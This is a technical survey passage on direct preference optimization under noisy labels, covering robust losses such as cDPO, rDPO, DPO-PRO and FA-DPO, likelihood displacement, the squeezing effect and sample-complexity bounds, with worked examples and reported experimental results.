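When labels are flipped at a rate of ε = 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 shows up as 0.74, and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. At β = 0.1, the ideal difference in log-ratios drops from 22 to 10.5. Even a unanimous preference shows up as 0.8, so with enough labels on each pair no margin would exceed 1.39. Flipping labels at a fixed rate below one half shrinks the margins DPO learns but doesn't change their sign, because p̃ is above one half whenever p is.

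Label flips also break the Bradley-Terry structure. If judges prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, the model implies a probability of 0.988 for A over C. Flipping 20% of the labels at random changes these probabilities to 0.74, 0.74 and 0.79, but under the model, two preferences of 0.74 would imply 0.89 for A over C. The labels now have a non-zero triangle-curl even though the judges fit the model exactly.

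A developer can't tell from one pair which problem they have, because 74% of the labels could reflect either a true preference of 0.74 or a preference of 0.9 with some labels flipped. This makes published noise rates hard to interpret. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise at 20–40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences along with incorrect ones. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed 27% of the time, which could happen without any flips. *RE-PO* lists more specific causes of wrong labels, including inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and careless or adversarial annotators.

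### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

If the flip rate is known, the direct approach is to model it. The probability of an observed label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and its negative logarithm is the exact loss. By Jensen's inequality, moving the logarithm inside the average gives an upper bound,

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed this loss in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). It amounts to label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε. For a single label, the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, so training stops increasing the margin at about 1.39 when ε = 0.2.

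Smoothing prevents infinite margins, but it worsens the bias from flipped labels. Flips pull the observed preference towards one half, and smoothing pulls the fitted preference further in the same direction. If the flip rate and the smoothing parameter ε are both 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 in the data and 0.64 in the fitted model.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, undo the flips instead. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m). Their robust DPO (rDPO) loss is

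[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

rDPO works because its loss, averaged over label flips, equals the loss on clean labels. Let m be the margin in favour of the true choice. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m). With probability ε the label has flipped and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m). When we average the two cases, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(m). In effect, rDPO replaces the observed share p̃ with (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.74 back into 0.9 when ε = 0.2.

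The table compares the fitted margins, with ε = 0.2 throughout.

| Loss | One label | Seven wins in ten | Standard error | Unlimited labels, true margin 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | infinite | 1.61 | 1.74 | 2.20 |

Only rDPO's estimate approaches the truth as labels accumulate, but with ten labels it is the least certain. With one label, rDPO behaves worse than DPO. The corrected share is (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.33, which no probability can match, so the loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

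| Loss | Weight at m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Exact loss | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The rDPO weight is always DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.2 it never falls below a third. A margin with no opposing labels therefore grows steadily instead of slowing down. Only labels on similar pairs can oppose it, so rDPO depends more on shared parameters than DPO does. *Provably Robust DPO* avoids this problem in its theorem by assuming that the parameters stay within a fixed bound. The exact loss, by contrast, gives little weight to a label that the policy strongly contradicts, because that label has probably been flipped.

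Removing the bias increases the variance. For a given margin m, flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). At m = 3 this is 2.0 with 20% flips and 7.3 with 40%, while the average loss is 0.05. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε, but omitting it doesn't help because the signal shrinks by the same factor.

Their error bound for the estimated parameters grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The multiple is 2.8 at 20% flips, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. (How the bound depends on the amount of data and the number of parameters comes up later.)

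The correction also requires the right ε. The theory assumes that the developer knows ε, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Underestimating ε is safer than overestimating it. Suppose the true preference is 0.9. If labels flip 20% of the time and the developer assumes 10%, the corrected preference is 0.8, which is too low but harmless. If labels flip 10% of the time and the developer assumes 20%, the corrected preference is 1.03, which is above 1, so the margin diverges even with unlimited labels.

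Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. They kept pairs with a clear difference in a sentiment classifier's score, flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With the flipped labels, SLiC reached 0.90, DPO 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. When they used the same ideas to train reward models for PPO, the unbiased correction gave 0.94, smoothing 0.87 and no correction 0.78. Smoothing therefore raised the average reward when used to train PPO's reward model, but lowered it when used in DPO (as cDPO).

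In a second test, with ε set to 0.1, Llama-2-7B's win rate was higher than the supervised model's by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO.

These results favour rDPO, but some of the gain may not come from correcting labels. For weak preferences, flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 2ε, and rDPO divides by the same factor. At 40% flips, rDPO therefore behaves much like DPO with a β one fifth as large. Isolating the benefit of the correction would require comparing rDPO with DPO at a lower β.

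### Hedging against uncertain preferences

A developer who doesn't trust any single flip rate can instead use distributionally robust optimization, which prepares for the worst case within a limited range. Earlier versions for DPO, such as Dr. DPO, let an imaginary adversary reweight the whole dataset. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this adversary can concentrate on prompts and responses that rarely occur. In their method, DPO-PRO, the adversary can change only the preference probability of each pair.

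Let q be an estimate of the probability that judges prefer the first response, taken from several votes or from a model judge. The adversary may pick any p with

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the size of the range. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at an end of the range. It is q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the policy favours the first response and q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it favours the second, cut off at 0 and 1. Training then uses this p in place of q, at almost no extra cost.

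Because ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus √(ρq(1 − q)) times the absolute value of the margin, as long as the cut-off doesn't apply. This penalty is largest when preferences are divided. With ρ = 0.1, the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22 at q = 0.7 and is exactly zero for any q between 0.35 and 0.65, so weak preferences have no effect on the policy.

The size of the range can also be interpreted statistically. The standard error of a share q estimated from n votes is √(q(1 − q)/n), and setting ρ = 0.1 moves q by one standard error for n = 10. The method is a mild form of pessimism about labels rather than about unfamiliar responses.

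If each pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, so the range shrinks to a point and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. The pairs with the least reliable estimates therefore get no protection unless the developer first smooths their labels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for data with several votes per pair or with probabilities from a model judge.

In the main experiment, they trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using preference probabilities from a reward model and adding simulated label flips. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which that reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's chosen response.

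| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The paper describes DPO-PRO as ahead at every noise level on this measure, but both baselines beat it at 30% flips. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO led only at 60%. That is a strange test of robustness, because flipping 60% of labels turns a true preference of 0.9 into 0.42. The labels then favor the worse response, and the best policy is the one that learns least from them.

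In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions that decide which mothers in an Indian health programme should get live phone calls. GPT-4o-mini voted ten times on each of 9,500 pairs. Without added label flips, DPO-PRO's win rate was 35%, compared with 55% for DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO's win rate was 64%, compared with 45% for DPO. Nothing in the theory explains why adding noise would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so the measurements are probably very noisy.

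*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), an earlier version of this work, argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about preferences, because goals such as "prioritize older individuals" are ambiguous. This is right about ambiguity, but random label flips at a known rate do average out with more data.

### How much noise ranking can tolerate

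In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) study how often a model trained on noisy labels still ranks new pairs correctly, meaning with a positive margin. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and similar losses. It follows training for a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, which is closer to real training than a theory of the minimizer.

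They study two kinds of noise. In mislabelled data, each clean label flips with probability ε. In uncertain data, judges prefer one response to another with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the true reward difference between the two and a larger ω brings the judges closer to guessing. This second kind of noise reflects divided preferences rather than errors. With unlimited uncertain data, DPO would learn reward margins of Δr/ω, which has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by ω.

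In their model, prompts fall into two clusters, according to which of two one-token responses is right. The network represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and γ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the error rate is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, as long as ε stays below one half by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N / N), where N is the number of labels. The noise rate does not appear in the bound on the error. Below the threshold, flips cost almost nothing, and as ε approaches one half the error rises roughly linearly to 50%. Staying below the threshold takes a number of labels that grows at least as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithms. This is the same dependence on ε as in the rDPO theorem, but here the developer uses the ordinary loss and doesn't need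 to know ε.

The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Random flips shrink the average gradient by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, so the policy learns the right order from enough data. The sizes of the margins, which determine how far the policy moves, are still wrong, and Im and Li's guarantee does not cover them.

Simulations with 512 dimensions, up to 2,000 points and 100 runs per setting showed the predicted pattern for all three losses. Accuracy withstood the most noise when clusters were tight and labels were plentiful. Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's behaviour datasets, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. The model's representations separate the two sides clearly for "willingness to make acausal trades" and much less clearly for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy was robust up to a higher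 noise rate on the first dataset.

The same ordering appeared across models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated the two sides best and tolerated the most noise, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worst on both. Im and Li therefore suggest measuring the separation before training and using a noise-aware loss when the separation is small. This check takes little compute, but the theory behind it concerns one-token responses, and long answers that differ in many ways may not form two distinct clusters.

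They also remark that the theorem still applies if each label has its own flip rate and ε is the average. That can hold only if the flip rate is unrelated to what the pair contains.

### Errors with a pattern

Suppose annotators get tired and flip 60% of the labels on pairs of long responses, but only 5% of the rest. If a fifth of the pairs are long, the average flip rate is 16%. For a long pair with a true preference probability of 0.9, the expected probability in the noisy labels is 0.42, and collecting more labels only increases confidence in this wrong value. Correcting it using rDPO with the average flip rate gives 0.38, which is even further from 0.9.

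*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors of this kind. Its method, FA-DPO, uses the exact loss with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. When the predicted rate exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign and the policy learns the opposite of the label.

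To test this, they built a randomly initialized noise model from such features and flipped the labels of the pairs it scored highest. The table shows the percentage of clean UltraFeedback pairs that Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked correctly.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
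| ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

At 40% patterned flips, rDPO did worse than guessing, which fits the example above. FA-DPO's performance hardly dropped, and it also came first with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The differences in answer quality were smaller. As added flips went from none to 40%, DPO's win rate against the supervised model fell from 67.0% to 64.4%, while FA-DPO's rose from 66.9% to 69.8%.

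The test suits FA-DPO well because the flips came from a logistic model, the same kind of model FA-DPO uses to find them. When no flips are added and any label errors are natural, its lead in accuracy shrinks to about two points and its win rate is no better than DPO's. The theory also doesn't cover learning the policy and the flip rates together from an imperfect start. One theorem shows that the policy is right if the flip rates are right, and another shows that the flip rates converge if the policy is right.

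Several other methods use the model's own judgment to find bad labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the margin to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and then reinforces, reverses or neutralizes it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair. It also describes earlier methods that treat wrong labels as rare outliers or detect them through differences in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model.

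*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives full weight to labels the model agrees with and less to those it contradicts. The paper proves that a simple linear version recovers the true direction of preference even when a fixed fraction of labels is flipped, if the initial fit already points the right way. In its language-model experiments, the win rate did not fall as flips rose from 10% to 30%.

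Trusting the model in this way to catch flipped labels can exaggerate the majority's preference when judges honestly disagree. If 73% of judges prefer the first response, a model that has learned this contradicts the other 27% of labels, although all of them are correct. Halving their weight raises the estimated margin from 0.99 to 1.69, and removing them makes it infinite because the remaining labels are unanimous. Luo and colleagues also report that their method beat DPO trained on clean labels, so part of its advantage must come from something other than removing errors.

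A consistent bias is harder still to detect. Suppose a longer response is worse by 0.5 reward units, but judges give it a bonus of 1 for looking thorough. They prefer it with probability 0.62. These labels contain no flips, and they fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly if length is part of the reward. A model trained on them with DPO learns to write longer answers. FA-DPO can't represent this bias because its features depend on the size of the length difference, not on which response is longer. Only outside information, such as careful labels on a sample of pairs, can reveal it.

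Some systematic differences between labels reflect who the annotators are. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the developer knows each annotator's group. They add the group to the prompt and minimize the DPO loss of the group that currently has the highest loss, raising that group's weight during training. On survey data from different countries, this improved results for the worst-served groups.

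Much of the benefit comes from adding the group to the prompt. Suppose one group prefers the first response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. If the prompt doesn't identify the group, the policy has to use the same margin for both, and the worst-case loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which matches neither group's preference. With the group in the prompt, the policy can use a different margin for each.

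The worst-case rule also handles noisy labels poorly. A group whose members answer at random has a loss of at least 0.69 under any accurate policy, so the rule can give it most of the weight even though the policy can learn nothing from its labels. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative and also consider a compromise between the worst-case and average losses.

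## Why chosen responses can become less likely

Even a correct label only compares two responses. The DPO loss depends on their probabilities only through the margin, which is the difference between their log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one's from 0.10 to 0.005. The margin rises by log 10, or 2.30, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But a total probability of 0.145 has moved from the pair to unlabeled responses. A policy that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.182 and 0.018 has the same loss and keeps the pair's total probability at 0.20.

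The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall in log-probability on held-out test pairs.

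Papers often conflate two explanations for why chosen responses can become less likely. One is that many policies minimize the loss, including some that rarely give a chosen response. The other is that gradient steps on a network with shared parameters shift probability toward some responses and away from others.

### What the minimum leaves open

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. Each pair's single label pushes its margin towards infinity, as in the previous section. The loss then approaches its minimum under any policy that drives every rejected response's probability to zero and keeps every chosen response's probability above zero, even if only at one in a billion. The policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on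 responses outside the dataset, whatever the value of β.

More labels on the same pairs would make the margins finite, but the loss would still not determine the total probability of the responses in the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a policy that minimizes the loss still does so after the probabilities of all the responses in the data are reduced by the same factor, no matter how the remaining probability is spread over other responses.

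Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use this freedom to argue for PPO. In their example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first is preferred to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO can't produce it, because the KL penalty would be infinite. They conclude that the policies PPO can reach are a strict subset of those that minimize DPO's loss.

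That conclusion holds only if the reference model gives the third response zero probability, but a language model gives every response some probability. A reward model fitted to one comparison doesn't determine the third response's reward either. If the reference model gave that response one chance in a million, then at β = 0.1 a reward only 1.5 above the first response's would make the same bad policy optimal for PPO. PPO does differ from DPO in that its reward model may generalize better and it measures its KL penalty on the responses it samples, including those outside the dataset. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

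Xu and colleagues also report a much worse failure when they trained Code Llama 34B on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. With ten submissions allowed per problem, the supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems. After one epoch of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. PPO, which used test cases as its reward, reached 22.4%. The fragments are consistent with probability moving to unlabelled text, but the pass rate doesn't measure where the probability went.

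### Which minimum training approaches

Training may never reach a bad policy, even if that policy minimizes the loss. Suppose every response had its own score, with probability proportional to exp(score). A gradient step on one pair would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. If both responses started with probability 0.10, the chosen one would be at 0.28 and the rejected one at 0.03 when training reached the loss in the first example. The chosen response never loses probability in this setup, so training on a single pair can make it less likely only if responses share parameters.

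Kim and colleagues reach a similar result for a single step. In their analysis, the step makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit reward predicts. Consistent with this, training a language model on one pair made the chosen response and another similar in meaning more likely, and the rejected response less likely. When they took one step on a large batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities between responses, which let the update for one pair change the probabilities of responses in other pairs.

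Fisch and colleagues give an example in which one can follow the whole course of training. Their policy draws each word independently, with one parameter per word. Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and judges prefer "very good" to "very bad". "Very" appears in both responses, so its parameter does not change. Training raises the parameter of "good" by t and lowers that of "bad" by t.

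| t | Difference in log-ratios | "very good" | "very bad" | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.99 |

The chosen response becomes more likely at first, but its probability then collapses as a response that repeats the distinguishing word gains most of the probability. This can happen even when the labels aren't unanimous. If 73% of judges prefer "very good" and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at t = 5. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that probability shifts towards repetitions of the word that most distinguishes the chosen response, and does so faster when the two responses are similar. A real language model can avoid this in ways the toy model can't, because it conditions each word on the previous ones.

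The drop in the probability of chosen responses overlaps with the problem of a limited policy class. Gopalan and colleagues showed that the best response can lose probability at the minimum of the loss, even with unlimited correct labels.

### Similar representations

Razin and colleagues look for the cause in the network's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden representation. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector, called its unembedding. If both responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Every other token's score rises or falls according to how well its unembedding lines up with that direction.

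Suppose, for example, that unembeddings have one dimension, which runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden representation in the positive direction, which makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", a step of size 2 changes them to 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" has become the most likely response.

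Razin and colleagues observed chosen responses becoming less likely in real models. They used statements that a model must agree or disagree with in one token, ran one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, and then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen response's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
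|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The fall in the last row is the largest, but it is benign because the model still answers yes. Some of the gains in the other rows were also benign, such as "No" with a leading space. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited capacity, multiple training examples, long responses or the supervised stage. These can make it worse, but none is necessary, because the falls occurred with one prompt and one token, as well as without supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

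For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden representations along the chosen response and H_l the sum along the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the CHES ranking. The order of the falls matched the order of the scores exactly, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses became more likely. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden representations predicted the falls.

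CHES partly measures length. Nearly all the inner products between hidden representations are positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version when they later filtered data.

### How safety training lost refusals

The most worrying experiment used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe request in the SORRY-Bench collection, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell similarly on test prompts.

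Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, because the models were already fairly cautious. These pairs resemble a choice between "No" and "Never", in that the label distinguishes one wording of a refusal from another. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers the probability of the chosen one, which makes compliance more likely. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also reduced the refusal rate.

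### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyze how a gradient step on one response changes the probability of another. To first order, the change is a product of three factors: the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the trained tokens, the similarity between the two responses measured by the network's gradients, and a correction that keeps probabilities summing to one.

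That correction has a side effect when training lowers a token's probability. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the leading token's score rises most. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The leading token gained 0.10, but the rejected token lost only 0.008. Nearly all of the gain came from the two middle tokens, which the preference labels did not cover. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected token is unlikely.

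Squeezing can't explain the one-token experiments. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the side effects of raising one and lowering the other cancel, so the update directly changes only those two tokens' scores. Squeezing begins only after the two responses diverge. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) nevertheless treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing.

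To test their account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses for 500 prompts, along with paraphrases and unrelated text, and all of these lost probability during DPO. They also took the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. These tokens don't form a text that the model wrote, but their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. This rise shows that the distribution became more peaked, which may be why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases.

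If this explanation is right, rejected responses sampled from the current model should do less damage, because they are less likely to be in a low-probability region. The refusal experiment limits how far we can rely on this prediction, because the models had written both responses in every pair.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined the explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy, whose loss is already small but which training still pushes on disproportionately hard. The 2026 paper on sharpness-aware minimization attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and proposes an optimizer that penalizes curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement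 learning method, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. Displacement remains unsolved, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to noisy pairs as well as pairs whose responses are similar.

### When a fall is harmless

A chosen response only has to be better than the one it was compared with, so the ideal policy may still make it less likely. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Judges usually choose B over A, but at β = 0.1 the ideal policy lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.00007. This is an improvement because nearly all the probability goes to C, which has the highest reward.

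The average log-probability of chosen responses can also fall because of the reference model from which training starts. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. If the reference model produces chosen responses in the same proportions as the data, their average log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref || π), which is never positive. Any departure from the reference model's distribution then lowers their average log-probability. The argument holds only when the reference model matches the data in this way, so it doesn't support *MaPPO*'s suggestion that DPO always makes chosen responses less likely. It does explain why displacement gets worse after longer supervised fine-tuning, as Ren and Sutherland observed.

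Probability may also move to paraphrases of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign in general chat training, because DPO often improves benchmark scores. But in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the probability of paraphrases fell faster than that of the chosen responses, so one can't assume that the missing probability goes to paraphrases. The log-probabilities of the training pairs don't show where it went, so a developer has to sample from the trained model and check what it now writes.

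### Filtering, penalties and distillation

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the drop in refusal rates returned. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer might get much of the benefit by selecting such pairs directly.

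Filtering can also discard useful labels. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, which labels responses for both safety and helpfulness. Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 80.8% and the helpfulness score from −1.6 to 2.5. In pairs with two safe responses, the labels recorded which response was more helpful. Removing those pairs as well raised the share of safe answers to 95.8% but lowered the helpfulness score to −2.9.

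DPO-Positive (DPOP) changes the loss instead. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes it as adding a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its initial value. The usual form subtracts λ times the fall in log-probability from the difference in log-ratios. In the first example, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 0.69, so with λ = 5 the difference drops from 2.30 to −1.16, and the loss treats the pair as wrongly ranked.

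DPOP's penalty blocks the fall in the chosen response's probability but doesn't control where the rejected response's probability goes. If the chosen response stays at 0.10 and the rejected one drops to 0.01, the difference in log-ratios is again 2.30, and 0.09 of the probability still goes to unlabelled responses. DPOP also penalizes harmless falls, such as B's. In the MMLU-Pro comparison described earlier, DPOP did better than DPO but only slightly better than IPO, which has no such penalty.

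A simpler alternative adds a supervised loss on the chosen responses, which has some guarantees (discussed under data coverage). In the refusal experiment, this loss prevented the drop in the chosen responses' probability, but filtering raised refusal rates more. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the gradient that lowers a rejected response's probability, depending on the pair's current probabilities.

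Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy is to train on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

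Fisch and colleagues return to an explicit reward model. Reward distillation fits a reward model r to the preferences and then trains the policy to minimize

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − m)²,

where m is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The targets are finite even if every pair has one label, and the reward model can score new pairs without further judgments. If the pairs cover every possible response, the minimizer is the RLHF optimum.

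On a limited set of pairs, however, this loss also determines only differences in implicit reward. The policy with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005 fits a reward gap of 2.30β perfectly. Distillation stops the loss from pushing the margin up without limit, but it still allows probability to move to responses outside the pair. The pessimistic version discourages this movement by adding a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref || π). In the first example, if the probabilities of the other responses are all scaled by the same factor, the penalty is 0.24 for the policy that moves probability out of the pair and 0.11 for the one that keeps it there. For any fixed odds within the pair, the penalty is smallest when the pair's total probability stays the same.

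The experiments tested robustness to biased data more than displacement. Fisch and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS on 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, varied how often the longer summary was preferred, and scored the results with the reward model that had supplied the labels. When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, generally did best in those settings, but building it required knowing which bias to vary. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the ensemble version won 65.8% of comparisons with the supervised model and DPO won 64.2%. Adding the forward KL penalty to ordinary DPO did not improve on distillation.

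## How many comparisons are needed

Ten labels on one pair leave its margin uncertain by about 0.7 either way, and a real dataset must determine the margins of many pairs at once. A sample-complexity bound is a theorem about how much data this takes. A typical upper bound guarantees that, with n independent comparisons, the error is below some amount at least 95% of the time. A lower bound gives an error that no estimator can beat on every problem. Most authors leave out the constants, so a rate such as d/n shows how the error changes with the data but only roughly indicates its size.

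### Which error a bound measures

The simplest measure of accuracy is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences, computed only on the pairs in the data. Some bounds instead limit the loss in penalized value, which is β KL(π || π∗) for a policy π. Others ignore the penalty and compare the policy's expected true reward with that of the best possible policy.

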